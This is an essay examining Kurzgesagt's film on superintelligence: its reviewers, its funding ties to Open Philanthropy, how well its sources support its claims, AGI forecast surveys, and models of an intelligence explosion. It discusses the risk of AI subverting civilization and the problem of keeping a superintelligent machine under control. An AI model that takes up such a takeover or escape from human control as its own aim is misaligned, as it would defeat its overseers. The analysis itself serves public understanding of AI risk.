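# Kurzgesagt's "A.I. – Humanity's Final Invention?" and its account of superintelligence

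## What is the film, who made it and who paid for it?

Kurzgesagt's *A.I. – Humanity's Final Invention?* is an animated film about artificial intelligence and where it may lead. The Munich studio published it on YouTube on 6 August 2024. Steve Taylor, a journalist and voice actor, narrates the film, which lasts 16 minutes and 43 seconds.

In VoiceTube's transcript, Taylor argues that intelligence gave humans control of the planet and that they are now building machines that could be more intelligent than they are. If such a machine matched the breadth of a human mind and then took over improving AI, its intellect might end up as far above people's as people's is above squirrels'. That could bring "unimaginable wealth and happiness" or end humanity. Taylor says the later steps are speculative and promises more videos on some of the possible futures.

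Kurzgesagt is German for "in a nutshell". Philipp Dettmer founded the studio in 2013, soon after graduating from the Munich University of Applied Sciences, and worked on it in his free time. Taylor has been its English voice since the first film, which explained evolution. Ten years later, about seventy people worked there. The main channel had some 20 million subscribers in early 2023, the year before the AI film, and has 25.8 million in 2026. In *A little about us*, on its website, the studio writes that it wants to leave people feeling optimistic: "we think a utopian future is possible".

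The studio also publishes its references. According to Kurzgesagt's *Our video process*, the staff begin each film with books and research papers, consult experts in the field, and finish their research by preparing a source sheet. The AI film's sheet is a long public web page that follows the narration almost line by line, with a reference and often a quotation under each claim. Experts did not check all of the studio's early work, as it admitted in 2019 when it withdrew two films from 2015, one on addiction and one on the European refugee crisis.

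### The basic terms

Narrow AI is software that does one kind of task well but cannot apply that skill to other kinds. The film's main example is the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997 and could do nothing else. Taylor also classes ChatGPT as narrow AI, although he calls it far broader than any system from a few years earlier.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that can do most or all of the mental tasks people can do. A superintelligence would far exceed the best human minds in nearly every field. The intelligence explosion is the hypothesis that AI able to improve AI would start a feedback loop leading quickly from AGI to superintelligence. Researchers use the term "takeoff speed" to discuss how long this would take. Taylor mentions months, years and decades, and adds that nobody knows.

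Taylor also never uses the terms "alignment" or "existential risk", which specialists would use immediately, but both ideas are in the film. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Taylor raises the worry behind alignment research when he wonders what the "motives or goals" of a superintelligence would be. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects, as in a world where people survive but can never recover their freedom. Taylor describes such a risk when he speaks of a civilization that cannot find a way to stop its own end.

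### The reviewers

At the top of the source page, Kurzgesagt thanks three people for their feedback. It describes Jonathan Richard Schwarz as a research fellow in foundational AI at Harvard University, Daniel Kokotajlo as an AI expert who worked for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, "at the time of our collaboration", and Robert Miles as a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Nottingham.

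Schwarz is a machine-learning researcher who works on systems that transfer what they learn from one task to another, a subject close to the film's distinction between narrow and general intelligence. Schwarz now lists posts at Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London and advises the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

Kokotajlo matters in AI safety as a forecaster and a dissenter. He worked on OpenAI's governance team and resigned in April 2024, four months before the film came out, so his work on the script probably dates from that spring or earlier. Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo* quotes him as saying he left OpenAI due to "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of ...". Three weeks after the film's release, Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported his estimate that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on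 the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. He then founded the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research leads to superintelligence within a few years (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*). His standing has grown since. He testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, and Lawfare has interviewed him about his group's plan for delaying superintelligence.

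Miles is one of the best-known explainers of AI safety to the public, through his own YouTube channel and his appearances on the computing channel Computerphile. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he has also helped two research organizations explain their work. One is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone. The other is the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that closed in 2024. Kurzgesagt cites both organizations in the film's references.

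Two of the three reviewers had already built careers around the danger that the film describes, and none of the three is known as a sceptic about it. They were well placed to catch an error in the case for concern, but less likely to object that the case as a whole was overstated. Kurzgesagt does not say what it asked each of them to check. Kreuzer, who fact-checks for the studio, writes in *scicomm club* that it sends him a script with specific instructions, such as to check the translations on two particular pages. If the experts on the AI film worked in a similar way, they checked parts of the script and not necessarily its argument.

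### The money

The film's advertised sponsor was Brilliant, which sells interactive online lessons in mathematics, science and computing. The advertisement takes up more than a tenth of the spoken words. Moments after asking how long people have before they must confront their future with AI, Taylor begins the advertisement by saying that "luckily" there is plenty of time to prepare, provided they are learning on Brilliant. The lessons include a course on how language models work.

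The studio also advertised a product of its own. The text under the video reads "Scared of an AI takeover?" and then offers a "Survival Kit for the Future" from the Kurzgesagt shop, with a warning that stocks are highly limited. The joke fits the studio's usual tone, but the shop has long been its largest source of income. Neither Brilliant nor the kit is a reason to doubt any particular claim in the film, though both sell better if viewers come away a little worried.

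A third source of money, Open Philanthropy, raises harder questions. Kurzgesagt states on the source page that Open Philanthropy sponsors the studio, but neither Taylor nor the text under the video mentions it. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna gave away much of their fortune through the foundation. In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving (2025).

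Kurzgesagt says in the same note that the foundation also supports several bodies whose work the studio used for the script: OpenAI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies) and Epoch AI (a research group that measures trends in AI). It says Open Philanthropy "had no influence on the content and messages of this video".

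Open Philanthropy published three contracts with the studio before the film. The first, from December 2021, paid for videos on effective altruism and on improving humanity's long-run future, and for translating existing videos. Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt — Video Creation and Translation* gives the sum as €2,413,800 over two years. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members rank risks from AI among the most important problems in the world. The second contract, from March 2022, paid for short videos on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube Shorts, some of them on the same themes. Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt — Short-form Video Content* gives the sum as €2,658,344, or about $2,978,000. A figure of €2.97 million also circulates, but it is the dollar amount mislabeled as euros.

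Under the third contract, Open Philanthropy paid another €1,600,000 for videos on effective altruism and the long-run future. It filed the contract under its work to enlarge the community of people trying to reduce global catastrophic risks. The three contracts total about €6.7 million. The foundation doesn't mention a film on superintelligence in its descriptions of them, and Kurzgesagt credits only Brilliant as the sponsor of this film. Still, a film about an invention that might end humanity would fit the purpose of the third contract very well.

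### The dispute over sponsors

Kurzgesagt's funding had already drawn criticism in December 2022, when a YouTuber who publishes as thehatedone accused the studio of having been "basically bought off by billionaires" in a video titled *How Kurzgesagt Cooks Propaganda For Billionaires*. The YouTuber estimated that the studio had received $7 million from billionaires' funds, twice as much as it had ever received from supporters on Patreon, a site where viewers pledge monthly sums. The first two Open Philanthropy contracts, worth about $5.6 million, and the $570,000 that the Gates Foundation gave in 2015 account for most of that estimate.

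Kurzgesagt answered on Reddit on 23 January 2023 that 65% of its income between 2020 and 2022 had come from its viewers, through the shop, Patreon and the advertisements that YouTube places on videos. Another 24% had come from commercial and institutional sponsorships and grants. The studio said that its own staff did all the research and that every contract it signed ruled out editorial influence.

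Two months later, Kurzgesagt released a film about its finances. According to Video Highlight's summary, *How We Make Money on YouTube with 20M Subs*, the shop had brought in 40% of revenue over the previous eight years, YouTube advertisements 13%, Patreon 9%, Open Philanthropy 5% and Gates organizations 3%.

These figures help both sides. The two big donors together had given nearly as much as all the Patreon supporters, which is a substantial sum but well short of twice as much. The accuser's comparison with Patreon, however, leaves out the shop, which earned more than four times what Patreon did. A studio with that income does not depend on one foundation to survive. But an average over eight years understates Open Philanthropy's share at the time, since its first contract came only at the end of 2021.

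The studio also describes the purpose of the money more narrowly than the funder does. According to Video Highlight's summary, Kurzgesagt said that Open Philanthropy's 5% went only to specific projects, such as new channels in other languages. The first contract did include translation, but Open Philanthropy put new videos on effective altruism and the long-run future first.

Two of those videos are *The Last Human* (June 2022) and *Is Civilization on the Brink of Collapse?* (August 2022). Kurzgesagt made the first, about how many people may yet live if humanity avoids disaster, in partnership with Open Philanthropy. On its website, the studio attributes the sponsorship to a shared interest in the far future. It made the second in partnership with William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, and released it the day he published *What We Owe the Future*.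 His book defends longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time.

One effective altruist complained on the movement's online forum that the earlier film didn't mention AI until the plug for MacAskill's book at the end, and found it much too cheerful about humanity's chances. Others on the forum reported that general viewers suspected the film was publicity for the book. The 2024 film takes up AI, which the earlier one had left out.

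The complaint that the MacAskill film left out AI is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy didn't control Kurzgesagt's scripts. The foundation had been spending money on the danger of AI since 2015, so if it had been dictating scripts in 2022, a film about the collapse of civilization would probably have mentioned AI. This fits Kurzgesagt's repeated statement that sponsors can't change details or conclusions. The contracts are not public, so viewers have to take the studio's word for it, though the studio has a strong reason to keep its word because most of its income depends on its audience's trust.

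According to Video Highlight's account of the finance film, Kurzgesagt acknowledged that sponsors may suggest topic areas, such as "global health" and "climate change". Open Philanthropy's contracts went further and paid for videos on themes that the foundation named. A funder that wants more people to think about catastrophic risk can pay for scripts on that subject without changing what they say. Kurzgesagt might have made the AI film anyway, since ChatGPT was nearly two years old by August 2024 and any large science channel had good reason to cover what might come after it. Nobody outside the studio can say how much the money affected the choice of subject, and a statement that the sponsor left the content alone doesn't cover that choice.

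The overlap between the studio's funder and its sources is even harder to judge. Coefficient Giving takes credit for having "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety from 2015 onwards, so anyone who reads up on superintelligence will come across its grantees. Their presence in the references does not show that the foundation steered the research. Kurzgesagt discloses more about this than it had to. It names the funded organizations at the top of the source page and also marks individual references, including a chart of computing power by Epoch AI and Our World in Data. Readers can learn from these labels who funded a cited work, but not which critics the studio's researchers read and left out.

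## What does the film argue, and do its sources support it?

The film's argument begins with the first brains and ends with superintelligence, and its sources get weaker along the way. Kurzgesagt lists dozens of references for the history in the first half but none for the claim that a superintelligence could end civilization.

### Brains, from flatworms to humans

Taylor defines intelligence as the ability to learn, reason, and acquire knowledge and skills, and to use them to solve problems. Kurzgesagt cites a book chapter by Wenke, Frensch and Funke (2005) and an Encyclopaedia Britannica article, and both support the definition. Neither supports the next sentence, "Intelligence is power", although the rest of the film depends on it. Taylor backs that claim with human history, in which working in large groups and passing on knowledge also play a part. If those account for much of humanity's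 power, a machine's intelligence alone would be a poorer guide to its power.

The film's biology is broadly right but imprecise in places. Brain tissue does use a lot of energy, nearly ten times as much per unit of weight as several other tissues, according to Isler and van Schaik (2006). Taylor says that flatworms had the earliest brains, but Riebli and Reichert (2015), whom Kurzgesagt cites for this, describe a continuing dispute over whether the first bilaterally symmetrical animals had a brain or only a net of nerves. These details don't affect the argument about AI.

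More importantly, Taylor says human intelligence slowly turned from narrow to general, like a screwdriver becoming a multi-tool. Kurzgesagt puts it more bluntly in its notes: "Humans have general intelligence, while animals do not." It cites *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* by Poirier and colleagues (2020), who reached a weaker conclusion.

In this kind of research, general intelligence means a statistical tendency for individuals who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Poirier and colleagues pooled 555 correlations between animals' cognitive abilities and found an average of 0.185, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The average was low, but its 95% confidence interval (0.087 to 0.287) excluded zero. They called this "relatively weak support" for general intelligence in animals.

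The study's correlations also show only whether the same individuals do well across tasks, whereas Taylor is talking about the range of problems a species can tackle. A species could be very versatile even if its members' scores on different tests were uncorrelated. But the argument depends only on the claim that humans are far more versatile than other animals, which few people would dispute.

### From early programs to ChatGPT

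The film's history of AI is mostly accurate. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and DeepMind reported that its self-taught program overtook the best chess software after four hours of training. But Taylor wrongly says AI began recommending YouTube videos in 2011. Kurzgesagt's own references include a 2010 paper by Google engineers about the recommendation system YouTube was already using.

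Taylor compares the programs of the 1960s to flatworms and the chess computer to a bee, but cites no source for either comparison. One of those early programs, DENDRAL, worked out the structure of molecules about as well as expert chemists, according to the Britannica entry that Kurzgesagt quotes. Flatworms can't do that, though they can find their own food, which DENDRAL couldn't. Taylor speaks of an "intelligence ladder", yet Bräuer and colleagues (2020), also among the references, argue that there is no "one cognition" and that animals evolve different skills in different environments. If they are right, there is no ladder for AI to climb either, and viewers can learn little about its future from ranking it among animals.

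He also says that machine learning lets algorithms "write their own code and improve themselves". Training a neural network changes the numbers that set the strength of its connections, but people write the program that does the training. Taylor acknowledges "massively oversimplifying" here, but viewers may still conclude that AI was already rewriting itself before the intelligence explosion he describes later.

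The description of ChatGPT has aged faster than anything else in the film. Taylor says that it can "help with some maths problems". That was fair for its time: Frieder and colleagues (2023), whom Kurzgesagt cites, found that GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT, could be used for undergraduate mathematics but failed at graduate level. (The same finding undercuts Taylor's line that ChatGPT was crushing all benchmarks at once.)

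On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's chatbot, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Two months earlier, OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

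AI has also progressed outside mathematics. In July 2026 the computer scientist Dawn Song wrote that AI agents could find and exploit weaknesses in real software. She was commenting on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies.

Taylor's word "narrow" already fit ChatGPT awkwardly, and it fits ChatGPT's successors even less well. But a system can be broad and still fall short of AGI, and the film has no term for such a system.

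Taylor's remark that ChatGPT "doesn't understand what it's writing" combines two claims, that it reasons poorly and that it grasps no meaning. Mahowald and colleagues (2024), the main reference, distinguish producing well-formed language from using language to reason and act in the world, and found models "spotty" at the second. Tests can settle how well a model reasons, and results from late 2026 have made the film's account outdated. Whether a model grasps any meaning is a philosophical question, which it can't settle by producing a valid proof. The film's argument doesn't depend on the answer, because Taylor defines intelligence as the ability to learn, reason and solve problems, and a machine that did all three without understanding would be just as powerful.

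### When do researchers expect AGI?

Taylor says that faster computers and more money will bring more powerful AI. The references support this. Amodei and Hernandez (2018), for example, wrote that more computing power seemed to lead predictably to better performance in many areas. But the references do not show that faster computers and more money will lead to AGI. Wooldridge (2023), a computer scientist whom Kurzgesagt also cites, thought it unlikely that language models alone would lead to AGI. Taylor leaves out his doubt but admits that "we don't know how to build AGI".

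He then says that "most AI researchers" expect AGI this century, "maybe already in a few years". The main reference is *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues. They wrote to all 2,652 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences of 2018. About 20% replied, most of them in autumn 2019, and 289 gave usable forecasts of human-level AI, defined as machines able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Together, these forecasts implied a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060.

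Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and then combined the curves, rather than counting how many researchers expected this by 2100. The type of curve they used assumes the milestone will arrive eventually, though some respondents may have thought it never would. Still, if the chance reaches 50% by 2060, it should be higher by 2100, so "most" is a reasonable inference from the survey.

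Kurzgesagt's second survey is consistent with the first. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reported a median forecast of a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of human tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50. The best support in the references for "a few years" is an economic model that gave 2028 as the earliest possible date and 2041 as the average. That is one modeller's estimate and not a view held by most researchers.

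The references omit the largest survey, although it came out seven months before the film. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, about 15% of those contacted. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. Citing it would have strengthened both halves of Taylor's sentence.

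But Grace and colleagues asked another group when machines could take over every *occupation*, and the 50% date moved to 2116. On that wording, Taylor's claim would fail, because the date falls after the end of the century. The two questions sound nearly alike, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of about 70 years. Answers to the question about tasks also depended on its form. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

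A more recent panel answered a question much closer to his. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the chance that, before 2100, most of them would agree that AGI exists (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). It defined AGI strictly, as a system on sale that outperforms a top-tenth professional at 90% or more of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2050 if it did happen. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave the same chance and a date of 2047. The experts are not all AI researchers, since they include economists and policy researchers, but the survey supports "this century" better than anything Kurzgesagt cites.

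Such forecasts may be unreliable, since AI has reached some milestones much earlier than experts expected. In 2023, the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within about 27 years. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved in three. In an earlier round of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert expected AI to reach 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

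Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that AI experts had generally expected slower progress than occurred. Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligence possible as soon as 2027. So Taylor's "maybe already in a few years" looks better now than it did in 2024. But progress on tests does not prove that AI will soon master every job, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts by several kinds of expert and found none of them especially reliable.

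The film also leaves out the case against AGI. Kurzgesagt's source page notes that some researchers expect AGI to take much longer or think it impossible, and cites *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* by Fjelland (2020). Fjelland revives an argument by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and holds that AGI is impossible in principle because computers "are not in the world" as people are. The word "most" allows for people like Fjelland, but the film could have explained in one sentence why they disagree.

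### A million copies

Taylor argues that even an AGI of average human intelligence would disrupt civilization, because it would think fast and be easy to copy. He says that AIs like ChatGPT already think and solve their tasks at least ten times faster than very skilled people. None of the three references Kurzgesagt lists under that line gives a speed; one is about copying software and two are about the cost of running AI. For a short essay, ten times is surely too low, since a chatbot needs only seconds. But producing text quickly is different from completing a task correctly, and no single figure could cover every task.

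Taylor adds that people could copy an AGI endlessly if they had enough storage. He doesn't mention that every running copy would also need processors, which cost more than storage. Kurzgesagt concedes in its notes that running AI is expensive, and cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis (2023) that ChatGPT needed nearly 29,000 graphics processors and cost about $694,000 a day in hardware.

There are 8 million scientists in the world, he continues, and he asks viewers to imagine an AGI copied a million times, working day and night at ten times human speed. A week has 168 hours and a standard working week has 40, so each copy would work 4.2 times as long as a person:

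1,000,000 copies × 10 × 4.2 = 42,000,000 researcher-equivalents

The UNESCO report behind Taylor's figure lists 8.854 million full-time-equivalent researchers in 2018. On these numbers, the copies would do 4.7 times as much work as all those researchers combined.

The calculation assumes that each copy is as good as a typical researcher, that the speed advantage holds for research, and that a million copies of one mind would not keep having the same ideas. Most importantly, it assumes that research is limited by thinking rather than by experiments or computing power. Suppose a human researcher spends 20 hours a week thinking and 20 waiting for experiments. A copy that thinks ten times faster would still wait 20 hours, so it would need 22 hours to do the same work. Running all 168 hours of the week, it would complete 7.6 human weeks of work instead of 42. A million copies would then equal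 7.6 million researchers, which is fewer than the world already has. They would still nearly double the world's research effort if someone built enough laboratories for them.

Computing power may matter most in AI research. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much slower the past decade's progress would have been with half as much of any one of five inputs. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the price of computing would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. Their answers varied widely and some respondents seem to have misunderstood the question, so this is only weak evidence that adding researchers, human or artificial, would help less than the sum suggests.

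Taylor also asks whether whoever controlled AGI would "suddenly own the economy". In one of the references, the economist William Nordhaus (2021) describes a future in which nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, but he doesn't say who they would be. Only a blog post by Naudé and Dimitri (2018) supports the idea of a single winner, and in the passage Kurzgesagt quotes, they assert this without arguing for it.

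### The feedback loop and the changed script

In the next step, an AGI does AI research, which speeds up progress and produces AI that is even better at AI research. In the script lines on Kurzgesagt's source page, by contrast, an AGI may "change its own fundamental nature" and make itself more intelligent, and some researchers fear that this process "may be inevitable" and incredibly fast.

In VoiceTube's transcript of the published narration, AI takes over AI research first, and an AI that directly improves itself is only a further possibility. The narration no longer includes the word "inevitable", and Taylor now says "This is all speculative" between two sentences that are adjacent on the source page.

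Other edits also make the script more cautious. On the source page, a passage about AGI becoming as capable as a human ends with "The scary thing is this could happen suddenly", which Taylor never says. Where the page distinguishes humans from "AI" by their general intelligence, the film has "current AI". The page probably preserves an earlier draft, though Kurzgesagt does not confirm this or say who asked for the changes. Nothing ties them to any of the film's three reviewers.

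The edits improved the script and removed a line that its reference did not support. Kurzgesagt cites Sarma (2018) for the sentence about AGI arriving suddenly, but Sarma discusses how quickly superintelligence might follow human-level AI. Sarma calls this transition a "hard takeoff" if it takes minutes, hours or days, and a "soft takeoff" if it takes many months or years. By this standard, the "months or years" that Taylor describes as incredibly fast would mostly be a soft takeoff, in which people might have time to intervene.

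The remaining references, by Yampolskiy (2015), the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the theory of self-improving AI. They show that some experts fear a rapid loop, which is all Taylor claims, but they don't show how common the fear is.

Grace and colleagues asked about the argument for an intelligence explosion, and the median respondent gave roughly even odds that it was broadly correct. Respondents also put the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at 10% within two years of matching them at every task, and at 60% within thirty years. These estimates are closer to Taylor's "decades" than to his "months".

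*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found researchers still divided over whether an intelligence explosion is possible and when it might happen. However, the first step of the revised script has become more plausible. *Pacing the Frontier*, a signed statement from July 2026, says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, but that nobody can predict exactly how much this would speed up progress.

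### "A god in a box"

Finally, Taylor imagines a superintelligence as "a god in a box" that could bring people wealth and happiness, or "could subvert civilization and bring about our end". Kurzgesagt lists no reference for either outcome, or for the earlier suggestion that a million AGIs might cure cancer and ageing. The nearest entry, for the line about a superintelligence's motives and inner world, points to two theories of consciousness, which concern whether a machine could feel anything, not whether it would act in ways that harm people.

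Taylor says only that the disaster could happen, which takes less evidence to support than a forecast. But it is the film's gravest claim, and a survey that Kurzgesagt cites for another point contains relevant figures. The median researcher in Zhang and colleagues' survey gave human-level AI a 2% chance of turning out "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, and a 20% chance of turning out extremely good. In the larger survey by Grace and colleagues, the median for the extremely bad outcome was 5%, and 38% of respondents put it at 10% or more. These figures are opinions, not measurements, but viewers would have learned from them that many researchers took the danger seriously and that most thought it unlikely.

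Before the advertisement, Taylor says people know only one thing for sure, which is that many of the largest and richest companies are racing to build ever more powerful AI. The statements Kurzgesagt cites from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta show that all three want to build AGI, but they do not describe a race. The employees behind *Pacing the Frontier* later supplied that evidence when they wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

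## Where do its ideas come from, and how have they held up?

The idea in the film's title goes back to Irving John Good, a British mathematician who broke German codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

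People would then have nothing left that they needed to invent, so Good called the machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote Good usually leave out this condition. Taylor omits it, and so does the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), even though MIRI exists largely because of the problem of control. The condition is demanding, because a machine that honestly explained how to control it would already be doing much of what people wanted.

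Good began the paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In a 1998 biographical note that Barrat found among his papers, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines. He had also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000. That forecast was wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on the date.

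Kurzgesagt does not list Good's paper among its references. By 2024 his idea had long been popular, partly through Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), from which the passage about Good comes. Tim Urban's two-part essay *The AI Revolution* (2015), on the blog Wait But Why, resembles the film even more closely, with a staircase of intelligence on which animals stand below humans and machines climb far above. The blog kottke.org recommended Urban's essay in February 2015 under the headline *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*. The phrase was therefore in use nine years before the film, and the studio could have picked it up anywhere.

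### Bostrom's growth model

Good argued that each machine could design a better one, but he didn't say how much better or how quickly. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who ran the Future of Humanity Institute, tried to answer both questions in *Superintelligence* (2014). Kurzgesagt's source page doesn't list that book either. Bostrom appears there only through a dictionary entry that mentions him.

Bostrom's model has two parts. "Optimization power" is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and "recalcitrance" is how strongly the system resists improvement:

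rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

At first, people do nearly all the work of improving an AI system. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the system starts to do most of that work. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, explains why each improvement speeds up the next only slightly before then. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working time searching. They save 0.05% of their time, so their next improvement comes only 1.0005 times as fast. If Google's products did nearly all its employees' work, the same 10% gain would speed up the next improvement far more.

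Bostrom thought recalcitrance would probably stay low after the crossover, and concluded that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years. Taylor's "months", "years" and "decades" leave out the fastest part of that range. The guide's writer found Bostrom's case weak because Bostrom never estimated how much the effort would grow or where the crossover lay.

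A simple version of the model shows why those quantities matter. Let *I* stand for intelligence, starting at 1, and let the system supply all the effort in proportion to its intelligence. Then:

dI/dt = I^r

If recalcitrance stays constant, r is 1. If it rises with the square root of intelligence, r is 1/2, and if it falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, r is 2. The units of time are arbitrary.

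| r | Solution | I at t = 0.9 | Time for first doubling | Time for second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | (1 + t/2)² | 2.1 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| 1 | e^t | 2.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

When r is 1/2, each doubling takes longer than the last, and when r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the times add up to 1 and *I* goes to infinity at t = 1. For any r above 1, *I* goes to infinity in a finite time. The dispute over the intelligence explosion is largely about the value of r.

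### Is r above 1?

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) objects that Bostrom overlooked the possibility that recalcitrance rises as a system improves. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels the extra effort, and intelligence grows at a steady rate instead of exploding. Benthall expects some rise because much of intelligence is prediction, and a system that rewrites itself to predict better soon reaches the limits of perfect accuracy and its hardware's speed. After that, it needs new data from the world.

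These limits are real, but they could lie far above human ability, in which case they would end an explosion without preventing it.

*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) makes a similar objection. If a system's first improvement adds half its original intelligence, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, its intelligence will never exceed twice the original, however often it improves itself. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) replies that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + .... Both papers are right about the arithmetic, but this series takes more than 12,000 steps to pass 10, so growth without limit can still be very slow.

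The philosopher David Thorstad argues against an intelligence explosion partly from the history of research, where good ideas get harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can stall progress, however fast everything else improves.

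The usual reply is that better AI could produce more AI researchers, whereas better chips never produced 18 times as many chip designers. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has examined whether improvements in software alone could start an intelligence explosion. Its researcher Tom Davidson contributed to the fullest recent account, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper focuses on software because a company can use a better program almost at once, while better hardware takes years to manufacture.

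They estimate that OpenAI's computers could generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. AI systems use about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher up to a day, so:

10,000,000,000,000 ÷ 500,000 = 20,000,000 researchers

They allow for a tenfold error in either direction and assume an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems. Even the low end, 2 million, is twice the workforce Taylor asks viewers to imagine.

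The next question is whether such a workforce could outrun diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues use a standard model from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research labor. λ measures how much progress rises with more labor, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, and the exponent r in the simple equation becomes 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 whenever λ exceeds β.

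Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data on three areas of AI research and obtained average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which puts r at about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality would then take 76% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would reach ten times today's pace after about a year and a half.

This is the best numerical case for an explosion, but it is fragile. In two of the three areas, the 90% range includes values of λ below β, which would mean no acceleration. The data also come from years when computing power was growing very fast, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers. But the estimates also leave out some kinds of software improvement, which could make them too low.

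The estimate of λ is also surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99, just below the threshold. This is only a rough check, since Ho and Whitfill estimated λ and β together, but it shows that a small change in the estimates could reverse the conclusion.

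The estimate also ignores limits on computing power. Chan and colleagues accept that software alone could not cause an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest AI models. Researchers can sometimes predict a large model's behavior from small ones, but nobody knows how far that will work.

Time is a further limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that the infinite growth in the table requires rounds of improvement that can take almost no time. Training a new model takes months, and some advances in chipmaking take decades. AI could shorten both, but probably not to nothing. Ord therefore expects any explosion to speed up for a while, settle into fast exponential growth and finally level off.

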